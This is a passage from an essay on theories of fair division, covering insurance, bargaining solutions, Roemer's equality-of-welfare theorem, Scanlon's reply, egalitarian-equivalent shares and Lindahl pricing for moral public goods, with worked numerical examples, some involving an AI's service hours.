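Bob is worse off than Andrea at an equal split in both examples. The results differ because the buyer puts money where one more unit would add the most utility, which is not always where the person is worse off. A disability that halves Bob's utility also halves the utility he gets from an extra unit, whereas one that costs him 40 units leaves him poorer, so he gets more utility from an extra unit.

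Fleurbaey proves a more general version of this. When an insurance market works well, people who faced the same prospects end up with the division that maximises the sum of their utilities, whatever happens. This works well for fire and theft, because replacing a stolen boat restores its owner's position. It can fail people who benefit less from money after an accident.

Real disabilities often combine these effects. Suppose a disability makes everything cost twice as much, so 100 units buy what 50 would buy for someone else. If a buyer has 100 units to divide between the disabled and non-disabled cases, and their utility is the square root of what they can buy, they would assign 33 to the disabled case. With logarithmic utility, where doubling what they can buy always adds the same amount, they would split the units equally. A more cautious buyer, whose utility is −1 divided by what they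 can buy, would assign 59 to the disabled case. So the same disability can lead to a tax on disabled people or a benefit for them, depending on how cautious the buyers are.

Roemer returned to the problem in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*. A veil of ignorance is an imagined situation in which people choose principles or policies without knowing some facts about themselves. The economist John Harsanyi used one to derive a theory of fair distribution, and Roemer found that a completed version of Harsanyi's argument implies that resources should be transferred from disabled people to able ones. In *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008) similarly found that formal models of Harsanyi's veil and Dworkin's can each conflict with giving priority to less able people. The conflict may depend partly on what the veil hides. *Taxation Behind the Veil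 of Ignorance* describes a model of taxation in which a veil that hides more, together with a further condition, removes it.

### What would ordinary people buy?

Dworkin asks what insurance people with ordinary ambitions and values would buy on average, which need not be what maximises expected utility. He thought that prudent people would insure for a decent standard of living but not for their community's average income. In 1981 he thought this cover would probably be well above the incomes below which Britain and the United States then paid benefits. He accepted that if people would insure for much more than he expected, justice would require much more redistribution.

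This gives him a partial answer to Roemer. Hardly anyone buys a policy that takes money from them if they become disabled and pays them if they stay healthy. But ordinary disability insurance mostly covers lost wages and the cost of care, which resemble Bob's 40 units. We can infer little from it about what people would want if a disability mainly reduced how much they could enjoy anything they bought.

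Averaging also gives some people less cover than they would have chosen. If half the population would have bought a benefit of $20,000 and half would have bought $60,000, paying everyone $40,000 gives neither group what it wanted. Brown mentions Fleurbaey's objection that averaging violates the separateness of persons, because one person's compensation depends on other people's attitudes to risk. Dworkin uses the average because nobody can find out what each individual would have bought.

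The philosopher Andrew Williams defends Dworkin in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, published with Michael Otsuka. He thinks egalitarians need to explain when helping the worst off takes too much from everyone else. Giving the worst off absolute priority could justify huge sacrifices for tiny benefits. If they get only some priority, someone has to judge how much. People's insurance choices set a limit that doesn't depend on an official's judgement.

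Otsuka argues that equal access to insurance isn't enough when nobody can buy full compensation at a reasonable price. Someone who bought the best policy available and then went blind would still envy sighted people. Otsuka recognises that removing all such envy could require "mutually shared misery", but he thinks other values can outweigh equality. Dworkin can't give that answer, because he denies that equality, properly understood, conflicts with other political values.

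To test whether equal risks are enough, Otsuka imagines that everyone faces the same chance of a terrible mental illness. At first, people can buy only expensive insurance for a treatment that barely works. Then a complete cure is discovered, and insurance for it is cheap. Otsuka thinks this brings society closer to equal resources. Dworkin disagrees, because people had equal opportunities to insure both before and after the discovery.

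Williams tries to reconcile these reactions by separating how fair the world is from how fairly people treat one another. Nobody acted unjustly by failing to provide a cure that didn't exist. People can still regret that some had to suffer, and in that sense the cure makes the world fairer. Williams takes Dworkin's theory to be about what people owe each other, so it doesn't need to count the cure as an improvement.

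Williams's main argument for letting people choose their own cover comes from the auction. If an auctioneer sold land only in plots big enough for a stadium, people who wanted a tennis court would have a fair complaint. Williams thinks a government makes the same mistake if it forces everyone to pay for full compensation, because some people would prefer less cover and more money to spend while healthy.

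He applies this to a case of Dworkin's, in which equally wealthy people all face the same risk of a disabling disease at forty. They should be free to decide how much insurance to buy. If everyone already knows who will get the disease, no such market can exist. Dworkin would then give those people the cover that others would have bought on average, or most often, if the risk had been equal.

This last step is the hardest to justify. In the original case, people who become ill could have chosen more cover, but someone born with a disability never had that choice and still gets only what an imaginary buyer would have wanted.

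Fleurbaey objects to judging the result by what people would have wanted before they knew their luck. An observer who knew from the start who would become disabled would regard that person's decision to save on insurance as a mistake made in ignorance. Fleurbaey accepts that people who face real risks may value being free to choose their own cover, and that this freedom can improve their lives even if they are later unlucky. But the hypothetical choice is set before birth, so nobody ever enjoyed the freedom to make it.

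He would judge people's situations after the uncertainty is over. One of his criteria, egalitarian equivalence, gives priority to whoever would need the least money to have their present well-being under some standard set of circumstances. Another, conditional equality, is based on how well off each person would be, with their actual resources and luck, if everyone had the same standard attitudes and ambitions.

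Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence both give Bob 80 units and Andrea 20 when disability halves Bob's utility. They can differ when people choose to take risks. In an example of Fleurbaey's, everyone starts with 40 units after the government has equalised inheritances. Cautious people keep their money. Of those who invest, three-quarters double it and a quarter lose everything. If cautious attitudes are the standard, conditional equality leaves the successful investors with 80 and the others with nothing, because they could all have kept 40. Egalitarian equivalence gives every investor 60 if average luck is the standard.

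Fleurbaey's criteria protect Bob much better than insurance does, but they bring back Williams's worry about how much others must give up. If disability cut Bob's utility to a tenth instead of a half, he would get 99 of the 100 units under these criteria and one under insurance. Both results are hard to accept, and both depend on comparing Andrea's life with Bob's.

### What would a bargain give a disabled person?

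The bargaining rules avoid both extremes, but only because this kind of disability doesn't affect the divisions they produce. Suppose Andrea and Bob bargain over the 100 units and get nothing if they don't agree. Without the disability, their utility functions would be identical and each would get 50 units. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky are scale-invariant, so halving Bob's utility doesn't change that division. His 50 units still give him 71% of his maximum utility, the same percentage as Andrea.

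Each pair in the next table gives Andrea's units, then Bob's. In the last column, Bob's utility is zero if he can't cover his costs.

| Rule | Disability halves utility | Disability costs 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Hypothetical insurance | 80 and 20 | 30 and 70 |
| Nash, from nothing | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from nothing | 50 and 50 | about 38 and 62, on average |
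| Equal welfare | 20 and 80 | 30 and 70 |

A bargaining formula uses only utilities, so it treats Bob the same whether he gains little from money because he is in constant pain or because he has trained himself to be hard to please. The scale invariance that stopped Louis from getting more by cultivating a taste for claret also stops Bob from getting more on account of his disability. If the father in Dworkin's example used this formula, he would have to treat his blind child and his playboy child alike whenever their utilities had the same shape.

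Bob's 40 units of costs affect the rules' results because they change which combinations are possible. But this doesn't always help a disabled person. If an illness left Tom able to use only five of an AI's ten daily hours, Kalai-Smorodinsky would give him 3.3 hours, just as it would if he had modest wants. A cautious insurance buyer generally wants more cover, which helps whoever turns out to be disabled, but the Nash solution gives Bob less if he becomes more cautious.

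Starting the bargain from equal shares, which prevents some other unfair results, doesn't help here. Andrea and Bob would begin with 50 units each, and any transfer would make one of them worse off, so neither formula would change the split. Bob would have 10 units left after his costs. If two users split an AI's ten daily hours equally, a blind user who needs four hours for reading and finding their way around would have one left for other projects, while a sighted user would have five.

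A designer could decide on compensation first and use the adjusted shares as the disagreement point. The blind user would then start with seven hours and the sighted user with three, and they could trade from there. Neither would have to accept less than they started with, so bargaining would preserve the compensation, but it couldn't determine its size.

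## Does counting resources avoid comparing people, or hide the comparison?

A designer who gives a blind user seven hours of an AI's service and a sighted user three has judged that one of them is worse placed than the other. Equal shares appeal partly because they seem to make such judgements unnecessary. They do remove the need to collect information about people when applying the rule, since you can cut a cake into equal halves without knowing who will eat it. But if you call the equal halves fair, you are still comparing the two people, because you are saying that neither has a stronger claim to the cake.

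### What each rule needs to know

We can test whether a rule uses Tom's utility numbers by changing them in the original ten-hour case and seeing whether the division changes. When he became as cautious about gambles as Mira, the Nash solution gave him five hours instead of 6.7, while equal division still gave him five.

If we instead double Tom's original numbers, the Nash solution stays the same, but the division with the largest total utility gives him 9.4 hours rather than 7.5.

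| Rule | What it uses about each person | What it compares between people | What else someone must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical split | Nothing | Nothing | Which goods to divide, and among whom |
| Equal-income market | Ranking of bundles | Nothing | Which goods to divide, and among whom |
| Hypothetical insurance | Choices of cover against misfortune | Nothing, if buyers consider only their own possible lives | Which misfortunes to cover, and how common they are |
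| Nash | Preferences between outcomes, including gambles | Nothing | Feasible set and disagreement point |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Preferences between outcomes, including gambles | Nothing | Feasible set and disagreement point, which fix the ideal point |
| Equal gains | Size of gains | Size of gains | Feasible set and disagreement point |
| Equal welfare | Ranking of outcomes | Levels of utility | Feasible set |
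| Largest total utility | Size of gains | Size of gains | Feasible set |

To equalise welfare, an AI would have to know, for example, that Mira with three hours is as well off as Tom with seven, but not how much either would gain from another hour. To maximise total utility, it would only have to know who would gain more from another hour.

So the equal-income market really does need less information than most of its rivals.

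### What happens if we forbid comparisons?

In 1951 Arrow considered methods that rank social options using only people's own rankings of them. He wanted such a method to meet three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, it should rank A above B. Its ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two options. And nobody should be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. He showed that with at least two people and more than two options, no method meets all three conditions for every combination of preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*).

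Under the second condition, an AI deciding whether to move an hour from Mira to Tom may consider only that Mira is against it and Tom is in favour. It must therefore treat the move the same way whether Mira has nine hours or one.

In 1970 Sen proposed letting the method use information about utility as well. If the AI knows that Mira is better off than Tom, it can favour Tom for that reason. Equal welfare and the utilitarian total avoid Arrow's result because they rely on this kind of information.

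The resource standard avoids Arrow's impossibility result by considering other options. The AI can ask whether Mira and Tom would both rather have Mira's bundle than Tom's. This means asking how they rank swapping bundles, which Arrow's second condition forbids, but it doesn't involve asking how happy either of them is.

The bargaining rules use the strength of each person's preferences, but that strength would be no help if the AI could consider only two options. Starting from five hours each, moving an hour to Tom lowers Mira's utility from 0.71 to 0.63 and raises his from 0.5 to 0.6. Since the units are arbitrary, we could rescale either change to any size. The disagreement point lets the AI measure each change as a share of the person's gain over that point. Mira loses 11% of her gain and Tom adds 20% to his, and rescaling can't alter these percentages.

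### Where a comparison might be hiding

Even a rule that doesn't compare people may be fair only if some comparison between them is true. Suppose an hour of the AI's time would relieve Mira's chronic pain but only improve a rhyme in Tom's opera. Giving them equal budgets seems fair only if they have the same amount at stake.

A defender can reply that equal budgets give people equal claims without implying that they have equal stakes, just as giving everyone one vote doesn't imply that an election matters equally to every voter. This is a good reply to the charge that the rule contains a false estimate of people's gains. But it assumes that a person's claim shouldn't grow with what they have at stake, a moral view that Mira may reject.

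Economists can make the charge of a hidden comparison more precise. When returns don't increase, as here, any efficient division also maximises some weighted total of people's utilities. For the even split of hours, Mira's utility must have 1.41 times the weight of Tom's. But that figure depends on the units used for each person's utility. If we double Tom's numbers, the weight on Mira's rises to 2.83 and the division stays the same. We also calculated the weights from the division rather than using them to choose it, so they don't show that the resource rule secretly counts her utility for more. Still, someone with a trustworthy common scale could calculate the weights on that scale and might find them indefensible.

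Insurance involves a more obvious comparison. In Roemer's example, the buyer who might become Andrea or Bob gave 80 units to Andrea and 20 to Bob, whose disability halved his utility. If Bob's utility numbers were doubled, the buyer would give each of them 50, so the buyer must put the two lives on one scale. The reply is that someone who insures against going blind compares two possible lives of their own, and their choice of cover shows how they weigh those lives. This reply is weaker when a government applies the average buyer's choice to Bob, who may see the two lives differently.

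The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats each person's best case as equal. If Mira's best case is a cure for a disease and Tom's is a finished opera, it counts half of one as equal to half of the other. A defender can say that each of them gives up the same fraction of what they could have had, which is a fact about each person separately. In *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, Chen and Maskin (1999) say something similar about equalising utilities. If each person can imagine their best possible outcome under any technology, we can score that outcome as 1 for everyone and equalise the scores without saying that one person is better off than another.

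Nobody has to claim that two people's best cases are equally good in order to score both as 1, but someone who thinks equal scores are fair still needs a reason to score them that way. The reason could be that people find equal concessions easy to accept, or that the best cases are in fact equally good. The second reason would be a comparison of utility.

The Nash solution treats a 1% increase in Mira's gain as making up for a 1% decrease in Tom's. Mariotti's argument for the rule doesn't assume these changes are equally important, because it holds whatever the true units of utility are. But the argument doesn't justify ignoring evidence that one of them is in agony.

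Comparisons between people are hardest to avoid when deciding what counts as a resource. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) allows the list to include internal resources, such as the capacity for positive experiences. Equalising that capacity would require measuring how much people enjoy things, but if it is left off the list, someone who lives in constant pain may get no compensation for it. The usual reply is that officials can recognise needs such as sight and mobility without measuring anyone's happiness. But they, or whoever instructs them, must still decide which needs matter enough to go on the list.

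### What bargaining theory throws away

Roemer objected in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986) that the bargaining approach describes every problem by utilities alone and so discards facts that justice depends on, such as which goods people are dividing and what they need them for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prize that two people can't share. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a coin toss decides who wins, whether each person would get one dollar or one would get one dollar and the other ten. A coin toss also decides who gets a drug that would save Tom's life or cure Mira's headache. The result is the same because the formulas use only the utilities, which in each case are 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

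An example from Chen and Maskin shows how this affects the ten hours. Suppose Mira gets half her maximum utility from her first 2.5 hours and half from the other 7.5, while Tom gets half of his from his first 7.5 hours and half from the last 2.5. Within each of these blocks, utility rises at a steady rate. Their utilities add up to 1 however the AI divides the ten hours, just as they would if both valued hours in proportion to their number. Both formulas therefore give each person a utility of one half, so Mira now gets 2.5 hours and Tom gets 7.5.

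Tom might need the long run because an illness slows him down, or because he likes long operas. Many people would want to know which before giving him three-quarters of the day.

Roemer (1990) showed that Nash's axioms hardly restrict the rule when they are applied to descriptions that include the goods. For any finite number of bargaining problems, we can choose an efficient outcome for each, and as long as the choices don't directly contradict an axiom, some continuous rule satisfies all the axioms and selects exactly those outcomes. Nash's proof gives a single formula only because he treats any two problems with the same utilities as the same problem.

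### Does equality of resources turn into equality of welfare?

Roemer claimed in 1985 that equal resources, properly understood, imply equal welfare. *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare* (Roemer, 1986) gives a proof that relies on a very general idea of resources. Roemer set out conditions that he thought any method of equalising resources should meet, and proved that the only method that meets them all is to divide goods so that everyone's utility is equal.

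| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Domain | The rule must give an answer for every possible economy, described only by amounts of goods and people's utility functions |
| Efficiency | No other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off |
| Symmetry | The rule treats people with identical utility functions alike |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the economy never causes a jump in the result |
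| Resource monotonicity | If the total amount of goods rises, nobody's utility falls |
| Consistency | If some goods are useful to only one person and the rule assigns those first, it divides the rest as if it had divided everything at once |

Each axiom sounds mild, but together they force equal welfare. We can see how from the proof of a closely related theorem by Chen and Maskin, which replaces the last two axioms with the requirement that nobody loses when people become better at using goods. Suppose again that Andrea and Bob have 100 units to divide and that his disability halves his utility. Their utilities are equal, at 4.47, only if she gets 20 units and he gets 80.

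Suppose Andrea and Bob are identical. Each gets a utility of 4.47 from 20 units, nothing more from the next 60, and at most 5 from all 100. By symmetry and efficiency, each must end up with 4.47.

Next, suppose Bob becomes worse at using the goods and needs 80 units to reach 4.47. Neither person can now end up above 4.47, because anyone who did would lose when Bob recovered, which the rule forbids. The only efficient division within this limit gives Andrea 20 units and Bob 80.

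Finally, suppose both improve until they have the utility functions we started with. Nobody may lose from an improvement, so both must still have at least 4.47. The only division that achieves this gives Andrea 20 units and Bob 80, so the rule has to equalise their welfare.

The number of units stayed at 100, and only people's ability to benefit from them changed. Resource monotonicity covers increases in goods, so Roemer needs the consistency axiom to extend it to changes in people. In his story, Andrea gets more out of corn than Bob because her body has more endorphins, chemicals that help produce pleasure. We could say that they have different utility functions for corn. Or we could count endorphins as a resource and say that they have the same utility function for corn and endorphins, but different amounts of endorphins.

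The consistency axiom requires the rule to divide the corn the same way under both descriptions. When Bob gets better at enjoying corn, we can then describe him as having acquired more of a good that only he can use, so resource monotonicity applies. The domain axiom ensures that an economy with suitable hidden goods always exists and requires the rule to cover it.

Chen and Maskin point out that, for the economies Roemer considers, the consistency axiom implies that only utilities matter, which is the assumption he criticised in bargaining theory. But Roemer took the theorem to show that a theory of justice must refer to particular goods by name, not that welfare should be equal.

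The proof also relies on unusual cases, such as the version of Andrea who gains nothing from her 21st to her 80th unit. Chen and Maskin note that with only one good and no increasing returns, an even split satisfies all their axioms. A designer who only has to divide one good can therefore avoid their version of the theorem by using a rule that doesn't cover people with increasing returns.

### Scanlon's reply

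Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, agreed with Roemer about bargaining but argued that only a believer in welfare would accept several of these axioms. Efficiency and resource monotonicity both measure gains and losses in utility. Someone who cares about resources could instead require that when there are more goods, nobody's bundle gets smaller by some standard for resources. Roemer can't state that version, because his descriptions don't record which goods a bundle contains.

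To illustrate the last step of the proof, suppose Andrea and Bob own 50 units each. Andrea can use only 20 at first, so Bob gets her other 30. When she becomes able to use them, she takes them back, and his utility falls from 4.47 to 3.54. Monotonicity forbids this, but someone who favors equal resources would say that Bob has only lost a windfall. Mira could similarly reclaim her spare hours when she found a use for them. The equal-income market also violates monotonicity, as when extra processors reduce user A's tasks from 4.1 to 2.25.

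Scanlon mainly objects to the consistency axiom. The endorphin story gives a resource egalitarian some reason to treat two economies alike when a hidden resource explains why one person benefits less. But the axiom applies whenever the utilities match, even if the goods are different and nothing is hidden. He mentions someone who enjoys certain crackers only with certain cheeses, so their preferences for crackers depend on how much cheese they have, but cheese isn't a hidden part of their constitution. The most natural reason to accept the axiom in every case is that utility sums up everything relevant to justice, which a resource egalitarian denies.

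He also offers a way to choose a list of resources. People with different preferences still share general interests in things such as food, shelter and education, and a list is fair if it measures how well they can pursue those interests. This differs from measuring satisfaction. Most people want an education that helps them form preferences they can defend on reflection, and wouldn't want to change a preference just because another would be easier to satisfy.

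Scanlon applies this to a society whose members have different religions. They share an interest in following their convictions, so the list could include protection from discrimination and the freedom to worship and publish. If people have fair shares of those things, the state should not concern itself with how satisfied each religion makes its followers. An AI following this approach could give Mira and Tom equal freedom to pursue their projects without estimating how fulfilling either project was.

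I think Scanlon's reply defeats the claim that equality of resources must become equality of welfare. Roemer's own later work also treats them as separate. In *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer model people who differ in how well they turn a resource into a comparable outcome. They find three axioms that together characterise two rules, equal resources and equal welfare.

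Scanlon doesn't show that a list of resources avoids comparing people. He says that people must argue about whether any list is fair by naming interests it neglects. If they add reading help for blind users but not singers for opera lovers, they have judged that the blind users' interest supports a stronger claim.

### Comparing people by equivalent shares

Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare people openly but try to do it without comparing their utility. They consider what fraction of all the available goods would leave someone exactly as well off, by their own lights, as what they have now. If $\Omega$ is the total stock of goods and $z_i$ is person $i$'s bundle, the fraction $\lambda_i$ is the number for which

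$$z_i \sim_i \lambda_i \Omega,$$

where $\sim_i$ means that person $i$ is indifferent between the two. People with a lower $\lambda$ count as worse off. One way to use the index is to choose an efficient division that gives everyone the same $\lambda$, which economists call an egalitarian-equivalent division.

With only one good, $\lambda$ is a person's share, so Mira and Tom get five hours each whatever they think about gambles. For the 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados, suppose Jones has $g$ grapefruits and Smith has the rest of the fruit. Jones would be just as well off with $g/12$ of everything. Smith values both fruits equally, so he would be just as well off with $(24-g)/24$ of everything. These fractions are equal when Jones has eight grapefruits, which is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when disagreement leaves both with nothing. The equal-income market gave Jones 12, so people who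 want equal resources still have to choose which version of equality they want.

They also have to choose what to measure bundles against. *Fairness and well-being measurement* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2017) defends two main families of measures. One resembles measuring by multiples of a reference bundle, and the other by the money someone would need at given prices. The next table applies several such measures to the fruit.

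| What we measure each bundle against | Jones's grapefruits at equality |
|---|---|
| Grapefruits alone | 12 |
| Equal numbers of both fruits | 8 |
| Two avocados for every grapefruit | 6 |
| Money, if both fruits cost the same | 12 |

Jones's and Smith's preferences don't change from row to row, yet the choice of measure can halve the number of grapefruits Jones gets. Adding avocados to the reference bundle makes it more valuable to Smith but not to Jones, so Smith needs more fruit to match the same number of bundles.

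Using the total stock as the reference seems less arbitrary, but it means that the ranking of two divisions can depend on the stock. Adler finds this puzzling in the review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*. Suppose Jones has eight grapefruits and Smith has four grapefruits and 12 avocados, so each has a $\lambda$ of two-thirds. Then someone discovers another 12 avocados in a warehouse that nobody can open. Jones's $\lambda$ stays at two-thirds, but Smith's falls to 0.44 because his 16 fruits are now a smaller part of the total. He then counts as worse off than Jones, although neither man's fruit or preferences have changed.

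Biswas has a different worry about egalitarian equivalence. If we gave everyone the imaginary equal bundle, they might not want to keep it. In his example of Robert and Mary, the bundle includes a fixed amount of work, and both would rather work less. He doubts that being equivalent to a situation people would reject makes a division just.

The method can also rank a person who has more of everything as worse off. Suppose Jones has 5 grapefruits and 20 avocados, Smith has 4 and 19, and we measure each bundle by the equal numbers of both fruits that its owner would find just as good. Jones would be just as well off with 5 of each, while Smith would need 11.5 of each, so Jones counts as worse off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept this kind of result because any rule that always favoured the person with less of everything would sometimes recommend a change that makes everyone worse off by their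 own judgment.

Whether $\lambda$ measures utility depends partly on what we call utility. Adler notes that $\lambda$ could be called utility, since it is a number that represents someone's preferences. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet require that the ranking stay the same if we replace anyone's utility function with another that ranks bundles in the same way. We could multiply all of Tom's utilities by a thousand, or square them, and his $\lambda$ wouldn't change. Mira and Tom can have the same $\lambda$ while she is delighted with her life and he is miserable. So using $\lambda$ to decide who has priority does compare people, but it doesn't compare how much utility they have.

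Avoiding that comparison makes it harder to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that, under some further conditions, even a slight preference for equality means their approach must give absolute priority to the worst-off. Suppose Mira has the same preferences as Tom but less of everything. Under this approach, taking 1,000 units from him to give her one would not make things worse, as long as she still had less of everything than he did.

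Adler would prefer to use utilities that can be compared between people, and to give worse-off people extra weight but not absolute priority. A large enough loss to Tom could then outweigh a small gain to Mira. But Adler admits that economists have no agreed way to measure such utilities.

In its basic form, the method also gives Bob only 50 of the 100 units, however much pain he is in, because it compares only goods that people can transfer. The method could help him if his bundle included his health, but someone would have to decide to include it and choose a reference level of health for comparing him with Andrea.

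## What if people care about the whole world and not only their own share?

An equal-income market treats each person as caring only about their own bundle. That assumption works for grapefruits and computing time, but much of what people value isn't in anyone's bundle. The woman who wants nobody to let wild animals suffer cares about what happens on every planet, but an equal share of the universe lets her protect the animals on only a tiny part of it.

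A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Poverty relief, animal welfare and a lower risk of human extinction are examples. Once such a good exists, people who didn't pay for it benefit as much as those who did, so everyone would prefer that others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

### Ten billion people and one shared good

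Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) sets out a simple model of the problem. People can buy three things. Basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, have steeply diminishing returns. Private goods, such as simulations of oneself, matter only to their owner. The third is a shared good that everyone values slightly, for instance new civilisations full of flourishing people. Person $i$'s utility is

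$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the dollars that go to person $i$'s basics and private goods, and $g$ is what everyone together spends on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion, so an equal share is $10,000.

Someone acting alone buys basics until another dollar of them adds only 0.025 to their utility, the same as a dollar of private goods. This happens at $400, where the slope of the square root, $1/(2\sqrt{x_i})$, equals 0.025. They spend the other $9,600 on private goods, for a utility of $20 + 240 = 260$. Nobody buys the shared good, because a dollar of it adds one five-billionth as much to the buyer's utility as a dollar of private goods.

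Suppose people agree that everyone will contribute the same amount. Each dollar per person then puts 10 billion dollars into the shared good, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of private goods adds, so people stop buying private goods and cut their basics to $100, where the slope of the square root is also 0.05. Everyone contributes the remaining $9,900 and ends up with a utility of $10 + 495 = 505$.

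| | Basics | Private goods | Shared good | Each person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The difficulty is that someone who kept their $10,000 while everyone else contributed would get about 755, with 260 from the money they kept and 495 from what others contributed. The gains also require at least five billion equal owners. With fewer, matching contributions would not make up for how little each person values the shared good.

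An AI that bargained over whole outcomes would choose the coordinated plan. If people who can't agree each spend their own share, the disagreement point is 260 for everyone. The coordinated plan spends every dollar where it adds most to the sum of these identical people's utilities, so no plan has an average gain above 245. Everyone gains this amount under the coordinated plan, and for a given average, the product of the gains is largest when they are equal. The plan is therefore the Nash solution and, by symmetry, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

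### Taxes and personal prices

A supporter of equal shares can reply that the budgets are equal in both rows of the table, and people only need a way to act together. Governments already provide one by taxing everyone and letting citizens vote on how to spend the money. In the model, everyone would vote for a tax of $9,900. Forethought tentatively favours this approach for the far future, with widely spread ownership and a government that can tax.

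A tax also takes money from people who don't want what it buys. Suppose two billion of the ten billion people don't value the shared good. The other eight billion would still vote for a tax of $9,900 per person, which would leave the two billion with only their basics and a utility of 10.

Personalised prices avoid this. In 1919, the economist Erik Lindahl proposed that people pay for a public good according to how much they benefit from it. In an ordinary market, everyone faces the same prices and buys different amounts, but *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) explains that in a Lindahl equilibrium, people face different prices and all demand the same bundle of public goods. The individual prices add up to the cost.

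If all ten billion people value the shared good, each pays one ten-billionth of a dollar per dollar's worth. At that price everyone wants $99 trillion of it, which costs each person $9,900. If two billion people don't care about it, their price is zero, and the other eight billion each pay one eight-billionth of a dollar per dollar's worth. At that price they want about $79 trillion of it.

| Rule, if two billion people don't value the shared good | Utility of those who value it | Utility of those who don't |
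|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no coordination | 260 | 260 |
| Tax of $9,900 on everyone | 505 | 10 |
| Personalised prices | 406 | 260 |
| Nash, from nothing | 408 | 255 |
| Nash, from each person's own share | 377 | 333 |

In the last row, the Nash solution pays each of the two billion $2,925, even though they give up nothing. It maximises the product of everyone's gains, so it can't leave anyone's gain at zero when money could raise it. If bargaining starts from nothing, the Nash solution comes very close to personalised prices.

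A theorem explains why they are so close. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) describes the case where people choose a lottery over public outcomes and each person values the lottery at its average utility. When budgets are equal, the Lindahl outcomes are exactly those that maximize the product of utilities.

We can check this with the 100 users who disagreed about a language model's style. Each user has a budget of 1/100. The price of direct answers is 1/60 for each of the 60 users who want them, and the price of gentler answers is 1/40 for each of the 40 who want those. Each user's price for the other style is zero. Users who want direct answers can afford them 60% of the time, since $0.6 \times 1/60 = 1/100$, and users who want gentler answers can afford them 40% of the time. So everyone demands the same mix of 60% direct and 40% gentler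 answers, which is also the Nash solution.

The earlier match between the Nash product and the equal-income market is a special case of the result for public goods, in which each public outcome is a division of private goods. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) extends that result to all utilities that have convex preferences and scale in proportion to what people receive. Forethought's model uses a square root for basics, which doesn't scale this way, so the third and fourth rows of the table differ slightly.

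Lindahl outcomes are also fair to groups, in the sense that no group could take its proportional share of the budget, spend it separately, and leave some of its members better off and none worse off. The uniform tax fails this test, because the two billion could take their fifth of the money and get 260 each.

Whether the imaginary market's result matches the Nash solution depends on the market's rules. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020), no one can demand more than one whole outcome, and the market can then have several equilibria. With two people, these include both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the fruit problem, the Nash division, which gives Jones 12 grapefruits, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, which gives him 8, would both be equilibria.

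Shared harms are harder to handle than shared goods. A group that wants its own theatre can spend its part of the budget on one, but a group that takes its part of a landfill can't stop the smell from reaching everyone else. Cookson and colleagues find that, outside some special cases, Lindahl prices for harms can produce notably unfair results, and the link between those prices and the largest Nash product no longer holds.

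### Why people may refuse to pay

Personalised prices give people a reason to hide what they want, a worry that *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) credits to the economist Paul Samuelson. In the example with two billion indifferent people, someone who falsely claims to be indifferent pays nothing and gets a utility of 654 instead of 406. Under Nash bargaining from people's own shares, the same lie also earns them the $2,925 and raises their utility from 377 to 698.

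People could try to solve the problem with an assurance contract, under which they contribute only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, the deal fails after a single refusal or mistake. But if 90% is enough, people can hope the contract will succeed without them.

Forethought works through a case with 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays $1, and the good is worth $9 to everyone. Signing gains a person $8 if exactly 899 others sign, since the contract would fail without them. If 900 or more others sign, it costs them $1 for nothing. People are therefore willing to leave their choice to chance when

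$$8 \times \Pr(\text{899 others sign}) = \Pr(\text{900 or more others sign}).$$

This happens when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only a third of the time.

Larger groups need much larger gains for the contract to succeed. With 100 million people who value the good 0.1% as much as private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, each person would still gain $900 for a payment of $1, but the contract almost always fails. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, but solving its equation gives about 0.1%.

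Paying signatories a small sum if the contract fails helps little, because people are tempted to refuse by the chance that it succeeds without them. Matching people's donations requires money from somewhere else. People who can edit their own minds might also make themselves stop caring about the shared good before anyone offers them a contract, so that a mechanism designer would leave them out and charge the others. Forethought hasn't ruled out that contracts with several rounds could work.

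It is more hopeful about evidential cooperation, which relies on the possibility that the universe contains vast numbers of agents who make decisions much as we do. Someone who funds the shared good gets evidence that these agents fund it too, and can't expect to spend selfishly while the others contribute. This argument only persuades people who think such evidence is a reason to act.

Contributions would be hard to check from another star system, because a computer simulating happy strangers would probably look the same from space as one simulating its owner. The AI that Forethought would put on every probe could inspect computers on site, enforce contracts that people had chosen to make binding, and perhaps collect taxes.

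### How much depends on the utility function?

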